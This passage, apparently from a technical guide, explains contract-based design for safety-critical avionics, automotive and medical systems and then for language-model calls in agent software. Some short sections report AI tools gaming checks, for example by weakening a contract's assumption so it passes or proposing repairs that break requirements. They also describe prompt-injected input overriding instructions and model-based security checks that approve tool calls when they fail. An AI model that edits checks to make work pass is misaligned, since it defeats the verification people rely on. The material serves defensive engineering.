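Other assumptions have no owner. Engineers can find them by listing every assumption next to the guarantee that satisfies it and the firm that gives that guarantee. A blank next to an assumption means that no firm has taken responsibility for it. This is harder when the list crosses company boundaries, and *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) describes distributing safety work along the supply chain as one of the challenges in applying ISO 26262. Gaps can also go unnoticed when one supplier documents its assumptions less carefully than another. In an example from Šljivo and colleagues, one component's timing contract states the compiler settings it depends on, while a related component's contract omits them.

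It may also be impossible to observe whether an assumption holds. The loader program must stop when the operator moves the control lever, and one contract assumes that the lever's signal never goes missing. A lever at rest sends zero, so if the software also treats a missing signal as zero, it cannot distinguish a resting lever from a broken wire. Trying to write a check for the assumption makes this problem obvious. Adding a counter that changes with every message would solve it, because the receiver could detect a missing signal when the counter stopped changing.

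### Assumptions between aircraft systems

Civil aircraft developers follow ARP4754B, a guideline that starts from the functions of the whole aircraft and assigns requirements to systems, then to their hardware and software. Under it, developers have to validate assumptions by stating them explicitly, passing them on to the people they affect and justifying them with data. The Ariane velocity limit was never passed on as a limit to the people who chose the unit for the new rocket, and Boeing's assumption about pilots was not justified with data. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) further explains areas that developers may find unclear in practice.

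DO-297 covers integrated modular avionics, in which several aircraft functions share the same computers. It separates the roles of the platform supplier, the application suppliers and the integrator. The platform supplier documents the available resources and the conditions for using them, and each application supplier states how much processor time, memory and communication its program needs. Suppose three programs need 40, 30 and 35 percent of a processor's time. Each passes when it runs alone on a test bench, but together they need 105 percent. The integrator is the first to have all three figures, and so has to add them up. The platform must also keep the programs apart, so that a faulty one cannot take time or memory from the others.

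### The operational design domain as an assumption

Engineers could work out from Ariane's code that one value must not exceed 32,767. No one could read such a limit from a neural network's code, so its developers declare an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the component is meant to work. In a contract, this domain is the assumption, and the component's required performance within it is the guarantee.

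Under guidance that the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, published in March 2024, applicants first describe the operating conditions of the whole system, then refine them into a domain for the learned component. The refinement can add parameters that matter only to the component, such as the brightness and blur of a camera image. Applicants trace each parameter to its system-level counterpart, if it has one. Experts in both system integration and component development then review the parameters' ranges and dependencies. The component's requirements must also provide for monitoring its domain in operation.

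The component's domain may be narrower than the system's. Suppose a landing aid must work whenever visibility exceeds 800 metres, but its learned camera component needs 1,500 metres. Between those two figures, the system needs another way to guide the aircraft, and it must measure visibility to determine when to switch. If either is missing, the component can still pass its tests within its narrower domain, but the aircraft is not protected outside it.

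Developers also have to show that they tested the whole domain. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, tried this for a learned system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its domain included:

- an altitude difference of up to 1,500 feet in either direction
- a climb or descent of up to 3,200 feet a minute for each aircraft
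- up to 60 seconds until the aircraft are closest

Dividing these ranges into 100, 32, 32 and 60 intervals would give more than six million combinations. The method removes combinations that are physically impossible or cannot affect safety, such as a large altitude difference a few seconds before the closest point. In the case study, this reduced the space to verify by roughly 60 percent. Coverage is complete when each remaining combination contains at least one tested scenario. Until then, the method lists the untested combinations.

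One scenario per combination is a modest standard, because a network that gives the right advice at one point may give the wrong advice nearby. Stefani and colleagues call coverage a prerequisite for correct behavior rather than a guarantee of it. Their method also excludes categories that have no natural numerical order. This seriously limits its use for the refund assistant, whose developers could declare a maximum message length but have no comparable scale for what customers write.

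In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) contrast aviation with the car industry, which they say tends to describe operational design domains through driving scenarios. *Specifying Operational Design Domain in Autonomous Driving for Comprehensive Data Evaluation* says existing definitions are often too ambiguous to check against a dataset. "Urban traffic in normal weather" could be an assumption made in good faith, but two engineers might disagree about whether the same video fits it.

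### Which standards are ready

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262 and connects a learned component's safety requirements to the inputs the component may receive on the road. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard.

The aviation documents are less settled. EASA released a third issue of its guidance in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The new issue adds further techniques, including reinforcement learning, and operations without a human present (EASA, 2026). In November 2025, the agency had proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Bailey (2025), it planned a second proposal for 2026 to bring them into the rules for individual areas of aviation. In a paper for a September 2026 conference,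 EASA (2026) still listed the November specifications as a proposal. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that the agency's framework offers limited guidance on turning assumptions about the system into evidence about the learned component.

The industry's own standard has two names, ARP6983 and ED-324, because the American organization SAE and the European organization EUROCAE are writing it together. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by their joint committee, gave June 2026 as the publication target. At the time of the presentation, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. It has since missed that target, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists ED-324 as a draft with a new target of 31 December 2026.

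The first edition will cover only components that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It will also exclude the two most demanding assurance levels for aircraft equipment, A and B. Level C normally corresponds to failures classified as "major", the category that Boeing chose for MCAS partly because it expected pilots to respond within four seconds. The exclusion depends on correct hazard classification, so a false assumption about the crew could allow a learned component into a function that is too dangerous for it.

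The committee's presentation also treats a deployed model as ordinary software, which is either correct or incorrect. That is hard to reconcile with its view that safety in machine learning means reaching performance thresholds and accepting some errors. A model that counts as "correct" because it meets a threshold can still give a wrong answer on the next flight, so the contracts of the components around it have to allow for wrong answers.

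### How far industry uses contracts

*A Systematic Mapping Study on Contract-based Software Design for Dependable Systems* (Okumus, Ramic and Kugele, 2025) is the widest survey of the research. It covers 288 papers selected from a search of three databases in July 2023. Of these, 42 concerned aerospace and 27 cars, while 165 fell into a residual group, many because they tested a method without naming an industry. Only 23 papers dealt with uncertain or random behavior, and only two with learned components. One of those two examined neural networks used for perception and control, and the other examined updated models for functions such as lane keeping. The search terms included "neural network" and "machine learning", so the choice of terms is unlikely to explain the low number. The search predates most work on agents built from language models.

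Okumus and colleagues conclude that industry has adopted the method only to a limited extent, and they plan to investigate why. There is also little evidence about its benefits. They found one study of how contracts affect software development, a year-long experiment with 16 teams on an industrial project that compared contracts with defensive programming, the practice of adding extra checks, which Meyer opposed. Okumus and colleagues describe the experiment but do not say which approach did better. An earlier survey of safety certification, which Iber and colleagues cite, found that only a few companies used contracts for components, and that those companies used Meyer's version inside program code.

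These findings probably understate how often engineers write assumptions down. A safety manual with assumptions of use serves much of the purpose of a contract, but a search for "contract-based design" would not find the firms that write such manuals. These firms have a financial reason to write them. Sljivo (2018) notes in *Assurance Aware Contract-based Design for Safety-Critical Systems* that the documented argument for a system's safety can cost more than the system itself. Reusing a part saves little if its new owner has to construct that argument again. Formal contracts, which a program can compare, are much rarer than these manuals.

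Carmakers may have a stronger reason to adopt contracts for software-defined vehicles, whose functions they keep changing through updates. Nitsche, Rakow and colleagues, from the German Aerospace Center and a partner university, report in *Contract Based Design for Software Defined Vehicles* (2025) that contracts have successfully described fail-safe modes and the phases of an update. They still want to develop, among other things, notations that ordinary developers find usable and tools for tracing, managing and monitoring contracts.

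## Checking that contracted components fit together

An engineer can compare one sensor's contract with one controller's by eye, but a flight control system has dozens of contracts that several firms keep revising, so engineers want rules that a program can apply. Such rules exist because a contract is a pair of sets of runs, and checking that two components fit means checking whether one set contains another.

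For example, a small drone might have a height sensor that assumes a temperature between −40 and 60 °C and guarantees readings within 2 metres of the true height, at most 20 milliseconds apart. Its controller assumes readings within 3 metres of the true height, at most 25 milliseconds apart, and guarantees that the drone stays within 5 metres of its set height.

### Satisfying a contract

With ¬A for the runs outside A, the condition for a component M to satisfy a contract (A, G) becomes

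M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A.

The saturated form of a contract replaces G with the larger set G ∪ ¬A. The sensor's saturated guarantee is that the readings are good or the temperature leaves the range. In *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021) used the proof-checking program Coq to confirm that the same components satisfy a contract before and after saturation. The formulas below all use saturated contracts.

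A contract is consistent if some component could satisfy it, and compatible if some environment could meet its assumption. For saturated contracts, this means that G and A, respectively, are not empty. A consistent contract can still be impossible to implement. Suppose a component receives a whole number and must output exactly half of it as a whole number. The contract is consistent because every even input has a correct output, but nobody can build the component because odd inputs have none. A contract is realizable if some component can obey it for every input that the assumption allows.

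### Replacing one contract with another

A contract (A′, G′) refines (A, G) when

A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G.

The replacement must assume no more than the original contract and guarantee at least as much. Suppose the drone's designers ask for a sensor that works from −20 to 50 °C and gives readings accurate to within 3 metres, at most 25 milliseconds apart. The sensor above refines that request. A sensor that is accurate to 1 metre but works only above −10 °C does not, because it assumes a narrower temperature range than the designers specified.

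This comparison shows why saturation is useful. At 70 °C the sensor may be 10 metres off without violating its contract, but such a run falls outside the request's plain guarantee, "within 3 metres". A program that checked every run the sensor's contract permits against that plain guarantee would therefore reject the sensor. The saturated request includes the run because the designers asked for nothing at 70 °C.

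The result of the check also depends on whether a number is a limit or an exact value. A sensor that sends a reading every 20 milliseconds fits a controller that needs readings at most 25 milliseconds apart, but it would fail the check if the controller needed them exactly 25 milliseconds apart.

### Joining two components

Composition derives the contract of a joined system from the contracts (A1, G1) and (A2, G2) of its parts:

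G = G1 ∩ G2

A = (A1 ∩ A2) ∪ ¬(G1 ∩ G2)

The joint guarantee is that both components meet their contracts. The joint assumption covers every run in which both components' assumptions hold, plus every run in which at least one component breaks its contract. Correctly built components never produce the runs in this second group, so the environment does not have to prevent them. Including these runs lets one component's guarantee satisfy another's assumption. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, a 2026 control engineering paper, describes the joint contract as the strongest one that the system satisfies when each component meets its own.

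For the drone, take any run in which the temperature stays between −40 and 60 °C.

1. If either component breaks its contract, the run lies outside G1 ∩ G2, so the second half of the formula puts it in the joint assumption.
2. If both keep their contracts, the readings are within 2 metres and at most 20 milliseconds apart. They are then also within 3 metres and at most 25 milliseconds apart, so both assumptions hold and the run lies in A1 ∩ A2.

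Every such run satisfies the joint assumption, so the drone's surroundings only have to stay within the temperature range. In the second case, the controller's guarantee also applies. The joined system therefore refines a contract that assumes the temperature range and guarantees that the drone stays within 5 metres of its set height.

The joint assumption changes if the sensor is slowed to one reading every 30 milliseconds and its contract is updated to match. In one possible run at 20 °C, the readings are 1 metre off and arrive 30 milliseconds apart, and the drone drifts 8 metres from its set height. The sensor meets its new contract. The controller also meets its contract, because its assumption is false. The run is therefore in G1 ∩ G2, so the second half of the formula does not cover it. The first half does not cover it either, because it requires the controller's assumption to be true.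 The joint assumption therefore excludes this run, even though the temperature was fine. It now requires readings at most 25 milliseconds apart, which nothing outside the drone can supply.

The sensor's extra metre of accuracy does not help. The real controller might work with 30 milliseconds, since its maker may have left a margin, but the contract does not guarantee it. The designers can buy a faster sensor, or ask the controller's maker for a second contract that allows slower readings if they are more accurate.

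Engineers can also work backwards to find what a missing part must do. The quotient of a system's contract by the contract of an existing part is the least demanding contract for the missing part. If the drone's designers have the controller but no sensor, they can use the quotient to work out roughly what to order, which is a sensor that gives readings within 3 metres, at most 25 milliseconds apart, whenever the temperature is in range. *Pacti* (2023) presents a tool that calculates such contracts. In one of its examples, a system must turn an input i of at most 1 into an output of at most 2i + 1, and an existing part delivers at most 2i. A second part that accepts values up to 2 and adds no more than 1 would complete the system. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) automates composition and quotient for contracts about sequences of events over time.

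### Several contracts for one component

One team may write a contract for the sensor's accuracy, which depends on temperature, while another writes one for its timing, which depends on the supply voltage. Both contracts describe the same device, so they have to be combined by conjunction or merging rather than by composition.

| Operation | Joint assumption | Joint guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Composition, for two components | (A1 ∩ A2) ∪ ¬(G1 ∩ G2) | G1 ∩ G2 |
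| Conjunction, for two viewpoints | A1 ∪ A2 | G1 ∩ G2 |
| Merging, for two viewpoints | A1 ∩ A2 | (G1 ∩ G2) ∪ ¬(A1 ∩ A2) |

Conjunction takes the union of the assumptions because the sensor must meet at least one guarantee whenever either assumption holds. At 70 °C with a normal voltage, its readings may be inaccurate but must still arrive on time. Merging, which Incer Romeo (2022) helped to introduce in *The Algebra of Contracts*, requires the sensor to meet both guarantees when both assumptions hold and requires nothing otherwise. A designer who merges the contracts when the drone needs conjunction allows the sensor to stop sending readings at 70 °C.

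The union is easy to get wrong. Kastenbaum and colleagues swap union and intersection in their paper's formula for conjunction, though the definition in their Coq code is correct.

### Working independently

Once an integrator has shown that the composition of the parts' contracts refines the system's contract, each supplier needs only its own contract. As Incer Romeo explains, any components that satisfy their own contracts will together satisfy the system's. Suppliers don't need to see each other's designs or finish at the same time. The sensor's maker can later shorten the interval from 20 to 15 milliseconds without telling anyone. Lengthening it to 25 would also work for this controller, but it would break the sensor's contract, so only the integrator, who has both contracts, can approve the change.

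The comparison uses only the contracts, so it works even for a component whose inner workings nobody understands, such as the refund assistant's language model. It could expose the assistant's mismatch between dollars and cents. But the conclusion depends on each component satisfying its contract in every run. Developers can only estimate how often a language model does so, so they need probabilistic versions of these operations.

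### Two readings of a broken assumption

When the sensor slows to 30 milliseconds, engineers can treat the controller's guarantee as void or treat the design as wrong. *OCRA*, by Cimatti, Dorigatti and Tonetta, describes a checking tool based on the second reading. The tool checks that the parts' contracts together imply the system's contract, and that each part's assumption follows from the system's assumption and the other parts' contracts.

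The difference matters when no system requirement depends on the violated assumption. Suppose the drone has a more tolerant controller and a flight recorder that needs readings at most 25 milliseconds apart. No requirement for the drone involves recordings. Under the first interpretation, engineers can prove that the drone holds its height without noticing the recorder's problem, but OCRA's second condition fails at the recorder's input.

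Cimatti and colleagues place AGREE, a tool from the aerospace supplier Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota, in the first group. The gap is smaller in practice, because AGREE also has to prove every component's assumption, as Backes, Cofer and colleagues (2015) describe in *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System*. It would therefore catch the recorder too.

### When each part relies on the other

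Suppose the height sensor points straight down, so its readings are accurate only while the drone tilts less than 20 degrees. The controller keeps the tilt below 20 degrees as long as the readings are accurate. Together, these contracts do not guarantee that the tilt will stay below 20 degrees or that the readings will be accurate. If the drone tilts 40 degrees and the readings are 10 metres off from the first moment, both components' assumptions are false, so neither component has broken its contract.

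The composition formula avoids this mistake. That run satisfies both guarantees but violates both assumptions, so the joint assumption excludes it. The result is safe but of little use, because it leaves a condition on tilt and readings that the drone's surroundings cannot meet. Engineers need to reason about time to remove that condition.

Divide the flight into short steps, and let the controller's contract promise a small tilt at each step if the readings have been accurate at every earlier step. The argument then has two parts:

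1. The drone starts level, so the first reading is accurate.
2. If all readings up to some step have been accurate, the controller keeps the tilt below 20 degrees at the next step, so the next reading is accurate too.

By induction, the tilt and the readings are fine at every step. The argument fails if the drone might start at a steep angle. It also fails if each part relies on what the other is doing at the same instant, because then neither condition can be established before the other.

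AGREE handles such loops by putting the components in a fixed order. To prove a component's assumption at a given step, AGREE may use every component's guarantees from earlier steps, but it may use current-step guarantees only from components earlier in the order. Backes and colleagues illustrate the danger of circular reasoning with two components that each assume a positive input and guarantee a positive output. If each component's output feeds the other with no delay, a careless proof would use each guarantee to justify the other.

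*Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022), which applies induction over time to computer networks, traces this remedy to work by Misra and Chandy in 1981. Its tool, Timepiece, explicitly includes time in each property, so it does not need a fixed order of components.

The remedy works for properties whose violation happens at a definite step, but not for promises to do something eventually. If two programs each promise to reply eventually after hearing from the other, both can wait forever without breaking a promise. AGREE cannot express such promises, but it can express deadlines. In *Compositional Verification of a Medical Device System*, Murugesan, Whalen and colleagues found this less of a restriction than it seems, because most systems need actions to happen within a set time. For systems that need progress without a deadline, Ben-Hafaiedh, Graf and Quinton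 (2010), in *A Contract Framework for Reasoning about Safety and Progress*, give a condition under which circular reasoning about refinement is valid.

### AGREE on a flight control system

NASA designed a quad-redundant flight control system for the Transport Class Model, a simulated twin-engine airliner. The system has four computers that check one another. Backes and colleagues wrote contracts for the whole system, for the computers and for three components inside each computer. AGREE proved the computers' shared contract from the three components' contracts in 115 seconds on a laptop. It then proved the system's contract from the four computers' contracts in 7 seconds.

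The system's contract had two guarantees. The first is that the average of the four signals sent to any actuator, a device that moves a control surface, stays within fixed limits however many units fail. The second is that the number of valid signals never rises, so a failed signal does not return. Both are much narrower than the original requirements. One of those was that the system "detect and mitigate" faults, which was too vague to formalize. Others specified a handling rating that depends on a pilot's subjective judgment. The two guarantees are necessary for good handling, but the proof does not establish that the aircraft would handle well.

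The team learned at least as much from the errors it found along the way. One requirement specified how to combine four sensor values when their spread was less than a tolerance and when it was greater, but not when the spread equaled the tolerance. The team noticed this gap while translating the English requirement into logic.

AGREE itself found a conflict between a requirement and the design over paired sensors. When the two readings disagreed, the requirement was to use an equivalent value from the satellite and inertial navigation unit. If only one reading agreed with that value, the design instead averaged that reading with the unit's value. The system's experts decided the design was right and changed the requirement.

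The engineers who wrote the requirements and those who formalized them had all missed the third error. Each computer multiplies its actuator command by a factor called the gain. One requirement set the gain to 0 after the command had failed, and another set it to 1 after a local data link had failed. If both failures happened, a computer could not meet both requirements. AGREE's realizability check produced this case, and the experts resolved the conflict by giving the first requirement priority.

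Backes and colleagues report that when a check failed, they often changed a requirement to match the design. A contract check can show that two descriptions disagree, but people who know the aircraft still have to decide which one is wrong.

### NASA's study of the same aircraft

Brat, Bushnell and colleagues (2015), in *Verifying the Safety of a Flight-Critical System*, studied the autopilot of the same simulated airliner with different tools. The model came without written requirements, so the team drew on federal regulations and Boeing 737 training material, and reduced 88 requirements to 20 properties that it might be able to check.

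The team first tried to prove each property directly. This failed for six of the 20, even with a five-hour limit, and the team proved those only by dividing the work among components. Three others concerned functions that the model lacked, such as automatic spoilers, so the team could not formalize them.

One property required the autopilot to climb at a chosen rate. The team divided it into four smaller claims:

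- The flight-path controller is on when the pilot selects its mode.
- The altitude controller is off when the pilot has not selected its mode.
- A controller that is off sends no commands.
- The flight-path controller, when on, pitches the aircraft in the right direction.

The third claim did not hold in the original model, where some controllers sent commands while off. The pilot's manual inputs also failed to override the autopilot on all three axes. Both faults arose because the model was incomplete, and the team fixed them before finishing the proofs.

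The finished proof of this property shows only that the autopilot commands a pitch in the right direction. Experts confirmed the assumption that the aircraft would respond by climbing, but nobody proved it. The project took about three person-months. Running the verification took about a fifth of one month, and most of the rest went into finding requirements, making them precise and writing down assumptions about physics.

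### Whole-system and component-wise analysis

The clearest test of whether contracts save computing time comes from a medical device. In 2013, Murugesan and colleagues analyzed the software of an infusion pump, which delivers pain medication into a patient's bloodstream. They checked the same 19 properties in two ways. When they gave a verification tool the whole model, it had proved 12 after an hour. When they used the same tool on the alarm component and the infusion manager separately, and AGREE to combine the results, they proved all 19:

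46.5 + 224.5 + 2 = 273 seconds

Combining the results took only the last 2 seconds. The figures do not include the human work of choosing properties for the two components. They also come from one device, for which the team had formalized about 30 percent of the top-level software requirements.

Murugesan and colleagues also found an interaction failure. The pump must not infuse while its drug reservoir is below a minimum level. The infusion manager stopped infusion whenever it received a critical alarm, as its contract required. But the alarm component raised the empty-reservoir alarm only while the pump was infusing, so a pump with an empty reservoir had to start infusing before anything could stop it. The remedy was a new component that reports whether infusion may begin. Most of the errors in the study were inside single components, but they found that the hardest faults to fix were in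 how they had divided the system.

A failed proof does not always reveal a real fault. A contract usually allows more behaviors than the component has, so AGREE can report a counterexample that the finished system could never produce. Murugesan and colleagues found some of these counterexamples very hard to interpret.

### What the proofs leave open

These proofs concern models of software. AGREE calculated with exact fractions, but most real programs use floating-point numbers, which are rounded, so a property can hold in the model and fail in the program. Both AGREE studies also assumed that all components run on one clock. In the pump study, the program that generates code from the model, the compiler, or the hand-written code that communicates with sensors and motors could still introduce errors.

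Component models can also diverge from the contracts. *From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* (2016) returned to the infusion pump and found component models with extra or renamed data fields that did not match the agreed interfaces. Engineers had copied properties from the contracts into another tool by hand. The copies became outdated as the contracts changed, so the two versions gave different results. The paper addresses this by translating the contracts automatically.

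No calculation with contracts can show that the remaining assumptions are true. For the drone, the algebra reduces the assumptions to a temperature range, but someone still has to find out how cold it gets where the drone will fly. Such a calculation could not have shown whether Boeing's assumption about pilots' reactions was true either.

### AI help with writing and repairing contracts

People spend most of their time writing and interpreting contracts, so language models could save a good deal of work. Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, has built an assistant called AGREE-Dog that explains AGREE's counterexamples in plain English, suggests repairs and reruns the full check. *Towards Trustworthy Integration of Generative AI in the MBSE Development Lifecycle* (Tahat, Amundson and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 test scenarios with faults planted in a model of a self-driving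 car. The assistant reached a version that passed every check. They report that repairs that used to take days or weeks took minutes in early trials. They also found that some suggested repairs violated the system's requirements.

A year later, a team from the same company moved on to writing contracts. *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Tahat, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) used 37 pages of English requirements for an infant incubator. An OpenAI coding agent without special guidance worked for 33 minutes and could not finish any contracts. With error reports from the verification tools and reusable rules for turning requirements into contracts, the agent produced more than 40 contracts and a program that the tools verified.

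The comparison probably overstates how much the rules help. The demonstration without them used an older model (GPT-5.1) than the one with them (GPT-5.2). The incubator was both the team's first model example and its benchmark, so success on an unfamiliar system would be stronger evidence. Much more capable models have appeared since, and they may not fail without the rules.

A more lasting problem is that an AI system can make a check succeed by changing the wrong thing. With the 30-millisecond sensor, the quickest repair is to change the controller's assumption from 25 milliseconds to 30. The new contract would pass the algebraic check, although nobody has shown that the controller can satisfy it. *CAPRI* (2026) addresses the same problem in mathematical proofs, where a proof checker may accept a repair that went beyond what the developer authorized. It uses a machine-readable list of which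 text the AI may edit and which it must leave alone, and a separate program enforces the list. *Event-B Agent* (2026) instead limits the AI to a library of small permitted changes and relies on conventional provers to check the result.

Neither safeguard helps if the contract was wrong from the start about what people wanted. *Better Specifications, Better Code* (2026) describes models trained to write a program's contract before its code. A further step checks for omissions and for formulas that disagree with their English descriptions, and tries up to five times to repair them. This step relies on judgment rather than proof because the original request is in ordinary language, which a prover cannot compare with a formula.

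## Writing contracts for language-model calls and tools

A language model may not satisfy its guarantee in every run, so the program around it has to test each reply before acting on it, or limit what a bad reply can do. Developers can write the contract for the call site, which is where the program sends a request to the model and acts on the reply.

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides such a contract into three phases. Preconditions restrict when the program may call the model and with what input. Prompt constraints cover the instructions, the requested reply format and settings such as the amount of randomness. Checks on the reply determine which replies the program accepts. These checks correspond to Hoare's postcondition, which for a model call is guaranteed only if the program checks it.

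A constraint also has one of three strengths. Suppose the refund assistant may look up only the customer's own orders.

| Strength | How the shop could apply the rule | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Requested in the prompt | The prompt tells the model to look up only this customer's orders | A mistake by the model, or text in its input that overrides the instruction |
| Checked in code | The scaffold compares the order's owner with the signed-in customer and rejects a mismatch | A bug in the check |
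| Made impossible | The lookup tool has access only to this customer's orders | Nothing that the model writes |

### Comparing needed and existing contracts

Weng and colleagues examined 496 call sites in 40 popular open-source agent systems, including coding agents, research assistants and programs that operate a computer for the user. A model's reply can have several parts with different uses, so they split the replies into 917 outputs. Of these, 48 percent either determined what the program did next or ran as code. In almost three quarters of those cases, no user saw the output before it took effect.

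A program's code shows which checks exist, but not which ones are missing. To find the missing ones, the team needed a contract for each call site that did not copy the code's omissions. Four AI agents, all running the model GPT-5.6 Sol, worked separately:

1. The specification agent read the call site and described its task, its inputs and the use of its outputs. Every statement had to remain true if developers replaced the current prompt format and checks.
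2. The derivation agent saw only this description and listed the constraints that the task needs.
3. The extraction agent saw only the code and listed the constraints that it enforces.
4. The comparison agent matched the two lists.

The derivation agent could include a constraint only if it could give a concrete failure that the constraint would prevent. The constraint also had to accept every legitimate reply and add something to the constraints already on the list. Three of the paper's authors reviewed the agents' work, making 17,428 judgments and checking all the work in most steps and a sample in the two largest.

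The programs failed to meet 63 percent of the 2,699 expected constraints. The failure rate was 47 percent for constraints in the prompt, 62 percent for conditions before the call and 72 percent for checks on replies. The most common failure was checking the right property only for some values or on some code paths.

Code checked something both before and after the call at 82 percent of the call sites, yet only 5.3 percent of the sites met their whole contract. Many of the checks tested only whether a reply had a readable format, when the task also required that, for example, the chosen action be one of those on offer. A reviewer who only counted checks would have approved most of these systems. The 5.3 percent figure adds little to the 63 percent figure, because a typical task had four expected constraints, and a program that met each one independently 37 percent of the time would meet all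 four only about 2 percent of the time (0.37⁴ ≈ 0.02).

The programs often enforced their own constraints more weakly than they needed to. In the prompt phase, 67 percent of the constraints were only requests to the model. Across all phases, 268 such requests concerned the form of a reply, which code can always check. The prompt of TradingAgents, a financial agent, asks for at most eight market indicators with exact names, but the code checks only that the reply contains a tool call. When a task required that an action be impossible, only a quarter of the implementations made it impossible, and 40 percent used a code check instead. Call sites whose replies determined what the program did next had little more protection than the others.

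### Which gaps can do harm

Ten patterns cover 99 percent of the 1,697 gaps. In the table, a gap is on a path to harm if a bad reply could lead to a harmful effect and the missing constraint would block or narrow that path.

| Gap | Number | On a path to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs not checked before the call | 330 | 3 |
| More tools or powers than the task needs | 90 | 10 |
| Task not fully described in the prompt | 242 | 8 |
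| Input altered, or not marked off from the instructions | 93 | 12 |
| Format of the reply only partly checked | 249 | 11 |
| Content of the reply not checked | 253 | 20 |
| Invalid reply or failed check treated as acceptable | 146 | 1 |
| Action not compared with those on offer | 138 | 23 |
| Rule stated in the prompt but not checked in code | 43 | 2 |
| Check missing on some paths | 101 | 23 |

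Including one unclassified gap, 114 gaps (7 percent) were on a path to harm. They came from 60 underlying faults, and Weng and colleagues triggered 38 of these. They patched each one to enforce the missing constraint, and every patch stopped the case that had triggered the fault. For 23 faults, the patch also blocked every known variant. Some of the other 15 needed a judgment about meaning that a simple code check cannot make.

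Some cases involved no attacker. JARVIS, a general-purpose assistant, asks a model to choose a tool from a list of candidates. In one test, the list was empty, and the model named a tool anyway in all five runs. The tools it named existed in the full catalog, and the program accepted them.

The 7 percent figure comes from a screening for security harm, which excluded gaps whose only effect was a failed run or a lower-quality result. It is therefore not a good estimate of how many gaps matter to users. A refund of 24 cents instead of $24 might well have been excluded, since the shop had authorized the refund and only the amount was wrong.

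### Checks that approve when they fail

STORM, a program that writes encyclopedia-style articles, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate. The prompt requests "Yes." or "No." with a reason number, and the program rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No". It therefore approves the topic if the model replies with a lowercase "no" or refuses to answer.

Google's coding agent Gemini CLI has an optional feature that uses a model to check whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. If the request to the model fails, or the reply is empty or unreadable, the feature allows the call. Two later guards would block the call if a check reported an error, but they never receive the error because the feature has already turned it into an ordinary approval. This is an interaction failure because the guards can work as designed and still let the call through.

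Only one of the 146 gaps of this kind lay on a path to harm, partly because the screening excluded gaps that need a non-default setting, such as an enabled optional feature. A check that approves on failure also does damage only when the check fails and the proposed action is bad. This combination is rare in tests but can become common during an outage, when every request to the checking model fails.

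*A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) describes software that checks conditions before and after each model call. When a check fails, the software sends the error message back to the model and retries. If the retries also fail, the program still runs its fallback code, so by design a broken contract never stops it. That is reasonable for a program that summarizes articles, which can return a plain excerpt, but a program that pays refunds has to fall back to paying nothing.

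### How far to trust the 63 percent

The 63 percent figure depends on judgments about what each call site ought to check. Weng and colleagues report very high agreement between reviewers, but the reviewers were judging constraints that an AI agent had proposed. Two people can more easily agree that a proposed constraint is reasonable than write the same list independently. Another team might have produced a shorter list and a lower figure.

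The specification agent had also seen the code, so its descriptions could have carried over some of the code's choices. Reviewers flagged 48 descriptions for this, and excluding them changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The study covers one version of each system and no closed-source products. The team ran its trigger tests on a single substitute model, so they show that a fault can occur but not how often it would with each system's usual model. In 15 of the 22 cases that never triggered, the model or its hosting service had declined to produce the bad value, but a different model might produce it.

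The method is still useful for writing contracts. A developer can drop a proposed constraint they disagree with, and the list will still include others that nobody had noticed were missing.

### A procedure for writing the contract

The study's criteria translate into five steps:

1. Describe what the call is for, what it receives and what uses the reply, without mentioning the current prompt or code.
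2. Give the description to someone who has not read the code, and ask how the call could fail. It might happen at the wrong time, do the wrong task, return a malformed or false reply, or cause a harmful effect.
3. Write a constraint against each failure. Drop any constraint that prevents no failure anyone can describe, rejects a legitimate reply or repeats another constraint.
4. Put each constraint in the earliest phase that can decide it, and choose a strength that matches the damage a violation could do.
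5. Write down what the program does when a check fails, including when the check itself crashes.

For the refund assistant, the first step could produce this description: "Decide from the customer's message which items in the order, if any, the customer wants refunded." The description does not mention an amount, and the order record already contains the price, so the number 24 never needed to pass through the model. If the model only selects items and the scaffold takes the price from the record, the model can no longer confuse dollars with cents.

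| Component | Assumption | Guarantee | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | The prompt contains the customer's message and one of that customer's orders, with numbered items | In at least 99 replies out of 100, the reply gives the numbers of the items the customer wants refunded, or the word "staff" if the message is unclear | The scaffold asks once more if it cannot read the reply, then passes the case to staff |
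| Payment tool | The amount is the refund due, as a positive whole number in the currency's smallest unit, and each refund has its own key | The customer receives exactly that amount, once | The tool returns an error and pays nothing |
| Scaffold | The lookup tool returns each item's currency, date and price paid after discounts | The model can use only the lookup tool, and only for this customer's orders. The scaffold pays for an item only if it is in the order, within the return period and not yet refunded | The scaffold pays nothing further and tells the customer that a person will reply |

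The 99 in 100 figure is a target the shop would have to confirm by measurement. The scaffold can enforce its own guarantee with conventional code, and it can prevent the model from making payments by never offering it the payment tool.

A tool's contract needs to specify details such as units. Stripe's *Create a refund* takes the amount as a whole number in the smallest currency unit, which is not always a hundredth of the main unit. In Square's *Working with Monetary Amounts*, the amount 100 means $1.00 in US dollars but ¥100 in yen. A scaffold that multiplied every price by 100 would try to refund a customer who paid in yen 100 times too much.

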